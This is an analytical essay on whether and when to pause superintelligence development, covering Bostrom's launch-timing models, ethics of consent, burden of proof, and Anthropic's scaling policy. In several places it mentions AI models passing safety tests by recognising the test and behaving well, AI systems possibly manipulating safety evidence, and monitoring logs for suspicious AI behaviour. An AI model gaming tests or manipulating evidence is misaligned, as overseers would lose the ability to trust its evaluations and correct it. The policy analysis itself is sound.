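The other four harms could come from a campaign for either kind of pause, even if it fails. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warnings. The campaign could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race. It could turn some supporters to violence and polarise the public. It could also lead AI companies to close ranks and push out their safety researchers. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign could do good, for example if governments fund more safety research as a milder alternative.

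The number of possible harms in the table is a poor guide to which kind of pause is better. A unilateral pause has fewer, but one of them, development continuing elsewhere, is nearly certain and could cancel most of the benefit. A treaty has more ways to fail, though good design could make several of them less likely.

If one country pauses alone, its rivals can continue openly with all their chips. Under a treaty, anyone running a secret project must hide its data centres, recruit researchers who might report it, and manage with fewer chips. The treaty could still serve its purpose despite some cheating, if the cheating were slow enough for others to discover in time. But a secret project might be less careful than a public one, because it could not ask outsiders to check its work.

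The jump in AI capability after a pause could be very large. Suppose that each year the total power of the world's AI chips doubles and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third. After a three-year pause that covered only large training runs, developers would have 216 times as much effective compute (8 × 27). If a treaty held growth in both chip power and efficiency to 20% a year, they would have only about 3 times as much. Bostrom points out that a large jump would also deprive society of the chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between.

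Officials could also raise the cap in small steps when the pause ended, if the two countries could agree on each step. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent most of the build-up by banning research into better algorithms and chips, and by allowing the Executive Council to limit chip production. But wolajacy thinks improvements in chips would be left to drive AI forward after investors had gone, and those restrictions would block these improvements too. A treaty that prevents a sudden jump would therefore make restarting slower and more expensive, so the choice of design depends partly on whether someone fears the jump or a permanent halt more.

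## Whose interests count and how much risk is acceptable

Many people alive at the start of a halt lasting several decades would die before it ended. How much that should count against a halt depends on whose interests matter, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about this.

Suppose two people agree that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, that thirty years of research would cut the chance to 1%, and that safe superintelligence would soon cure ageing and nearly all disease. With 8.2 billion people alive, launching today means 820 million expected deaths. But about 170,000 people die every day, so nearly 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year wait, most of them people who are alive now. Someone who takes the person-affecting view, which judges a policy by its effects on people who already exist, would therefore launch today.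 Someone who takes the impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of possible future people, would wait, because if humanity might last for millions of years, cutting the chance of losing that future by nine percentage points matters far more than a thirty-year delay.

### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom has worked out the person-affecting side in detail. He starts by comparing an immediate launch with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

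Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises the life expectancy of existing people when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved very hard to treat, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be two thirds.

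Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

He calls 1,400 years conservative, since AI might also prevent accidents and infections, but he has told readers that he picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. If it were 200 years, the limit would still be 80%. Even if a safe superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of ending ageing, and otherwise left people with their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit 77%. The result depends much less on the number of years than on counting a person's thousandth year of life as fully as their next one.

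### How long to wait

In practice the choice is when to launch superintelligence, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, each living person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, while research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining launch risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if research lowers the launch risk by more than the risk of dying during that year.

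If the launch risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the next year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points. The 2.5% chance of dying during that year is a loss only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the expected loss from waiting is also about two points. The two nearly balance, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by about five points and the expected loss is little more than one point, so the best wait is over nine years.

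In symbols, let m₀ be 1/40, m₁ be 1/1400, and r be −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction of the risk that research removes each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). The second column below gives that level, and the others give the wait for different starting risks:

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
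|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The waits are Bostrom's, with one correction. His table has 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, but his formula gives 31.4.

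Very slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because the research is soon finished. The best wait is longest when the research takes decades but reduces the risk fast enough to justify the delay. But if the risk is 99% and research removes none of it, the best choice is never to launch.

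The model's rule for when to launch depends on how high the risk is, and research lowers the risk whoever is alive. This answers one reader's worry that the launch would be postponed forever because each year's population would again have 40 years left and would choose the same delay. Bostrom does think people could keep postponing the launch if those in charge of it are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may prefer to wait.

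A more serious problem is the model's constant 2.5% annual death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. The model gets the average remaining life of 40 years right but puts far too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are not yet old. At the actual rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% loses about 0.6 percentage points to deaths but still removes about two points of risk, so the best wait would be several years rather than eight months. For the population as a whole, the model overstates the loss from short pauses about threefold.

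### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. That lowers the go/no-go limit to 44%, so the 97% figure in Bostrom's paper holds only if people don't discount future years at all.

He then adds two more assumptions. One is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The other is risk aversion, which makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

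| Assumption added | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Here, discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the distant reward but barely changes the danger of dying soon. It has the opposite effect if life after launch would be much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Further improvements to that later life matter less and less, because once the reward is very large, all that matters is the chance of living to receive it.

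The risk aversion in the last row is mild. Bostrom takes the value of a life to be proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between instant death and doubling their remaining life, but would accept the bet if the chance of death were 40%. Surely many people would refuse that too. With 50% risk and 10% progress, this person launches when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

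### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once developers have AGI, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes available, followed by diminishing returns. He summarizes the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully.

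In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. That rate jumps to 70% a year for the first three and a half months after AGI arrives, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With the discounting and risk aversion described above, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months if today's risk is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and five years if it is 95%.

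For someone who initially puts the risk at 50%, it falls to 39% by the time AGI arrives, to 27% after the first burst and to 20% at launch. If developers could reach AGI today, the best plan would be to do so and launch 1.3 years later, at a risk of 26%. Existing people would accept six extra percentage points of risk to avoid five years of deaths from ordinary causes.

Bostrom's rates of progress are assumptions, and the case for hurrying to AGI depends on a burst of progress once researchers can work with the finished system. They may learn less from it than he expects if models behave well because they recognise a test. The pause might also have to end early if someone stole the model, as Christiano fears.

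Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for precautions, but he estimates that lead at a few months, and many of the pauses he finds best last more than a year. If his numbers are right, pausing that long may require the sort of agreement he worries about.

Evidence gathered during the pause can change the best launch date. In a version of the model where nobody knows the true risk, developers test the system each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, responding to the results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

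Progress in ordinary medicine would be a reason to wait longer for AGI. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, a fifty-year wait would be no worse for them than a ten-year wait is now. Critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission matters because someone who expects biologists to slow ageing soon can share Bostrom's values, accept the rest of his model and still support a long halt.

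### What existing people want

In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader used this to construct a parallel case in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so this launch would also pass the go/no-go test, though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

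Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from letting technology advance, even if the averages were identical. Many egalitarians would object to the lottery because it would leave people with radically unequal lives.

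The reader answered that the lottery is better than the original gamble in one respect, because its survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble ends humanity 97% of the time. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to rank the gamble below a lottery they already find monstrous. This is a strong objection to treating average life expectancy as all that matters morally. Bostrom doesn't do that, but his later models still lead to launches at a risk of 20% or more, and the same comparison applies to them with less extreme numbers.

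Other critics pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom accepts this, but thinks concern for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, and concern for parents and grandparents, which favours haste, may roughly cancel out. No similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to survive. He left that wish for a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he may not write.

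People disagree about how strong the wish for humanity to continue is. Those who think it is weak cite falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Those who think it is strong cite rules for storing nuclear waste safely for centuries. Birth rates are weak evidence, because a person can want no children and still want humanity to continue.

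A fairly modest concern for future generations would change the policy. Another reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. For every combination of risk and progress in the table, the launch came at least four years later. People would be giving up years they don't yet have, and would still expect to live 25 times longer than they do now.

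In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly to Bostrom's focus on people alive today and on their welfare rather than their preferences, though he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. One could answer that such people are confused about what they want, but Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour paternalism that would expose everyone to a 95% risk of death.

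He also anticipates the defence that Bostrom is only exploring where one view leads, but thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom replied to similar complaints from forum readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might deserve a place in a more complex view and that it helps to examine one part at a time. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that a minister who quotes the 97% figure as advice is misusing it.

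### Counting everyone who might live

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes two views of why extinction would be bad. On the "equivalence view", which Torres holds, it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On the "further-loss view", the absence of everyone and everything that would have come later is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of the further-loss view. He held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because humanity's whole future is lost only if everyone dies.

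The number of people in that future could be enormous. Torres recounts an estimate by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that the galaxy could support 10^45 digital people per century. If each possible person counted as much as a living one, the interests of even a much smaller population would outweigh those of everyone alive today.

Bostrom himself made the classic case for patience on these grounds in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and a delay only postpones its best period. One percentage point of extinction risk then shortens the expected future by ten million years, so removing it is worth a delay of up to about that long. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued cutting the risk by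 one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million human lives.

This doesn't mean waiting ten million years. Something else might destroy humanity first, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and superintelligence might prevent it. The timing rule is the same as before, but the yearly chance that a person dies gives way to the yearly chance that humanity does. If that chance is h, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). With the same forecasts about AI, the waits are:

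| Whose interests count | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| All future people, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 29 years | 38 years | 170 years |
| All future people, if that risk is 1% | 8 years | 17 years | 3 months |

The conflict is sharpest in the last column. Two people could agree that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that research removes 1% of the risk a year, yet one could want to launch today and the other in 170 years. But if the yearly risk from everything else is 1%, they would favor almost the same policy. The size of that background risk is therefore a major empirical crux for anyone who takes the impersonal view.

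*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that risk may be unusually high in the years just before superintelligence. AI could make pandemics easier to engineer before it helps to prevent them, and rival powers might fight over who will lead. The post estimates that the future is worth more if superintelligence arrives after a medium length of time than very soon or very late. A halt on new AI development would prolong the danger if it comes mostly from AI that already exists, but would reduce it if it comes from the race to lead.

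People who want growth can also hold the impersonal view. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, and that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

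An invented example, simplified to a single gamble, shows why. In it, a year of life at today's living standard is worth 1, and doubling everyone's income adds 0.2. If every later doubling also adds 0.2, ten doublings make a year worth 3, and an extinction risk of up to 67% is worth taking. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, even unlimited wealth makes a year worth no more than 1.4, and the limit falls to 29%. Doubling the length of life as well would raise the limit to 64%. People who already live comfortably may therefore see little reason to gamble for more wealth, and a longer life would be their main reason to take the risk.

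Defenders of both views apply them here to humans and their descendants. Bostrom sets aside whether AI systems might have interests of their own, along with other questions he calls "arcane".

### Who gains from haste

An average hides large differences in when people should want superintelligence to be launched. Under Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want a launch today, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. The sick, like the old, have reason to want an earlier launch because they may not survive until the odds improve. So do people whose lives are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

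Many moral views give extra weight to helping the worst-off, and Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for speed. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, and so less time to wait, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. This gap in remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

Bostrom considers a view he calls the "full cup", which favours delay. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, and the young could lose the normal lifespan they were counting on. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

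He cites as evidence a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports his claim that very old people value staying alive. But it counts against his assumption that a healthier life is worth twice as much as the one they have, because patients who would trade so little time for excellent health don't seem to value it that highly.

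His calculations also assume that everyone would receive the new medicine. If only the richest 1% did, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and a launch with a 25% chance of killing everyone would still pass the go/no-go test. The other 99% would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits, though he notes that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profit and glory. The people best placed to choose the launch date therefore have reasons to accept more risk than others would.

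### Risk without consent

A company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, whereas a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own. A 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, mostly among people who had no say. Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission that Häggström thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which he admits would amount to a ban.

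Bostrom thinks one can study how a choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects that the process that decides this will not be especially legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push it. But unlike the patient, most of the world currently has no way to refuse.

Someone can object to gambling on superintelligence without counting the interests of future people. Torres describes contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People could reasonably reject a principle that lets a few companies gamble with their lives, even if the gamble raised average life expectancy. Better odds may therefore not make the gamble acceptable to a contractualist.

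A halt also imposes risks on people without their consent. A patient with a fatal disease might lose their only chance of a cure because a majority preferred to wait. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which would make the developer's gamble harder to justify than the halt. For those who reject that distinction, the dying have as strong a complaint against a halt as everyone else has against a reckless launch. A worldwide vote would not settle the conflict fairly, because it would probably leave out children, who have the most to gain from waiting according to Bostrom's formula.

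## Who must prove what before development continues

Without a vote, policy depends on the default that applies while nobody can show whether a superintelligence would be safe. Governments use different defaults for different products. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a software company can usually sell a program until someone shows that it does harm. When Sacks warned against "an FDA for AI", he was partly objecting to treating AI like a medicine.

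When the evidence is inconclusive, people who put the burden of proof on developers want development to stop, while people who put it on critics want it to continue. The two groups can therefore recommend opposite policies even if they interpret every test result the same way.

### How weak tests let the default decide

Suppose that 10% of the models at some future level of capability are dangerous. A safety test passes 90% of the safe ones, but it also passes half of the dangerous ones, because they recognise the test and behave well. Country A lets developers continue only if they show that the chance of danger is below 2%. Country B stops them only if critics show that the chance is above 50%. The table compares this weak test with a strong one that catches 99% of dangerous models:

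| Test and result | Chance the model is dangerous | Country A (developers must prove safety) | Country B (critics must prove danger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, pass | 6% | Stop | Continue |
| Weak test, fail | 36% | Stop | Continue |
| Strong test, pass | 0.1% | Continue | Continue |
| Strong test, fail | 52% | Stop | Stop |

With the weak test, Country A stops every model and Country B stops none, so the result changes neither country's decisions. With the strong test, they make the same decisions. The burden of proof is therefore a crux mostly because tests are weak. The standard of proof also matters, because a pass on the weak test would be enough if Country A required only a chance below 10%.

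Current methods are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". If Nanda is right, Country A is asking developers for the kind of evidence that researchers find hardest to produce. Supporters of Country A's approach can answer that this difficulty is a good reason not to continue development.

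### The cost of each mistake

Country A will sometimes stop a safe system, and Country B will sometimes permit a fatal one. Either standard can be reasonable, depending on how long a stop lasts. If a stop lasts a few years, loses 2% of the value of a good outcome and gives researchers time to fix any fault, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fatal failure is above 2%. If the stop never ends, and a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as one that builds it safely, stopping is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%.

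The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that a government can lift a mistaken halt, but nobody can undo extinction. This argument is much stronger if developers can eventually meet the burden. If no evidence would ever satisfy the rule, a mistaken halt is permanent in practice. Even if the halt is lifted, some of the harm is permanent, because people who died while waiting for the technology can't be brought back.

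In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already favours caution. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental regulation, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay might cause irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the human right to life and conclude that states have a duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if their argument is right, the duty does not determine which measures states must take. Mandatory audits might satisfy it, and a government that feared a halt would lead to permanent tyranny could invoke the precautionary principle against one.

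### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to put the burden of proof on developers is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

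The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed the Statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Statement's prohibition could end. The practical difference depends on whether anyone could meet the Statement's conditions.

A government might measure scientific consensus with a survey. The largest survey of AI researchers so far, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Henry reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics thought the framing encouraged alarm, but even at the lower figure, researchers were far from a consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

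A government could, for example, require that nine in ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. It would then have to decide who counts as a researcher, but many of the people who know the systems best work for companies that want approval. The signatories want agreement that superintelligence "will be" built safely, not only that it could be, so the government would also need to ask about a specific plan. Researchers might trust a method but distrust the company that would use it.

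In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus on AI risks because the two camps have different worldviews that evidence may never reconcile. If so, the Statement's prohibition could last forever even if superintelligence could be made safe.

The public support condition concerns who has the authority to accept a risk. People could refuse a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The Statement does not specify which public must agree, or whether a poll, an election or a vote in a legislature would count. Häggström's standard, a majority of the world's population, would be hard to meet. An act of Congress would be much easier to get, but people outside the United States would have no say in it.

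The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll along with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, and the institute was campaigning for the prohibition. The figures are reasonable evidence that many Americans dislike the current course, but weaker evidence of how many would support a ban after hearing the case against it. Respondents might well answer differently if the question mentioned delayed cures or a Chinese lead.

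Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a stronger claim than these figures support when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That number seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom may have been undecided or wanted only light rules.

The prohibition's scope is also unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, which Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces, requires "essentially all" of them. A system that beat every human at 70% of cognitive tasks would be banned under Hardin's definition but probably not under the preamble's.

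### The case against acting on speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden on people who want restrictions. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could show whether it is, and they think catastrophic misalignment is such a risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects a future nobody can know in advance.

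They also reject policies that rest on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has a similar record or model for AI catastrophes, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies to any calculation that weighs the benefits of a pause against its costs. Such a calculation can still show which assumptions a policy depends on, but it can't establish whether they are true.

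Part of their case is the normative claim that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls a policy extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. In their view, precaution can therefore be legitimate, but its supporters must justify it.

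They would rather have governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could fund research into how criminals use AI and require companies to report failures. They could also help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures are useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. When worms spread across the early internet, defenders improved browsers and operating systems rather than restricting access to computers, and companies paid people to report flaws.

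Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with non-proliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so rivals can catch up within months and governments would need ever harsher controls to stop them. If the controls failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. It would also depend on a handful of models, so a flaw in one could expose many users at once.

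They probably underestimate how much chip supply limits frontier development, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, but better algorithms will weaken this bottleneck. Their argument about dependence on a few suppliers applies more to rules that let a few companies go ahead than to a halt that binds everyone, though a halt would still be hard to enforce.

They admit that resilience can conflict with controlling a superintelligence. Releasing model weights openly would spread defensive tools and competition, but it would make a dangerous system harder to contain. They recommend such steps cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, which governments can do only if they notice the difference in time.

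### When the evidence may come too late

Astronomers had about seven years to find out whether the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth. If they had expected to learn the answer only a week before the possible impact, governments would have had to start preparing even though the asteroid might miss. So a speculative risk can still call for early action.

Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks AI presents this kind of problem. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses this number, which he does not claim is precise, to show that several fundamental debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. Because he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, he wants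 development to pause now. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

Irving, Narayanan and Kapoor all distrust precise probabilities and expect the disagreements to last. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments lack the justification for drastic measures, while Irving concludes that a government that waits for better justification will act too late. Their crux is whether the world would get a second attempt after a failure. A hospital can restore its computers after a cyberattack, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a badly flawed system would fail in small ways first, and that people would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. This is also the dispute over whether developers can correct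 AI as it develops.

Irving's argument also needs a limit, because someone could invent a terrible story about almost any technology and say proof would come too late. One sensible limit is that the danger must be credible on existing evidence. According to Henry, Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto in November that catastrophe was plausible enough to prepare for, whether people put the chance at 5%, 50% or 90%. That may well be enough to justify preparation, which requires fairly little sacrifice. A halt requires far more, so justifying one takes either a higher probability of disaster or good reason to think preparation alone would fail.

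The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about thirty governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting may leave them unprepared or too late to prevent harm. The 2025 edition describes two kinds of scheme that might ease the dilemma. One requires specific safeguards once new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

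### Anthropic's threshold

Under a conditional commitment, development continues until a warning sign appears, and then the developer has to show that going further is safe. This is meant to satisfy both critics, who get a promise in advance, and developers, who avoid a halt based only on other people's fears. The value of the promise depends on who decides whether the sign has appeared and what must happen next.

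Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect" would also meet it, if automation is a plausible major cause and the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. Doubling the pace is a high bar, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

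Allowing expectations to count is a response to the evidence dilemma. Benchmarks measure finished models, so scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is one of a series of filings for its share sale, and the earlier ones show how the company's judgement changed. Anthropic had introduced the current form of the policy in February.

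Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares Anthropic's filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two judgements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend. The declaration may still have come late, since METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

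Little has visibly changed since then. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. A week after the declaration, it was still preparing to sell 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

The policy does not require a pause at the threshold. Anthropic plans to research much stronger security, keep logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached a version of that goal for its biological weapons safeguards on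 6 October, before it declared the threshold met.

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a rule much closer to Country A's. A developer at the threshold should make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and third parties should ideally judge that argument. The standard of evidence should be very high, because AI systems might have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic commits to delaying its own work to meet such standards only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety case.

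If a careless rival is close behind, neither commitment applies, although that may be when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to the company. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

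Anthropic also writes and interprets the threshold itself. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In October 2024, it had turned another threshold, for AI that can copy itself and operate independently, into a checkpoint that leads to more evaluation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. These changes may reflect honest learning, but a company with this much discretion can put off a burdensome obligation without breaking a promise.

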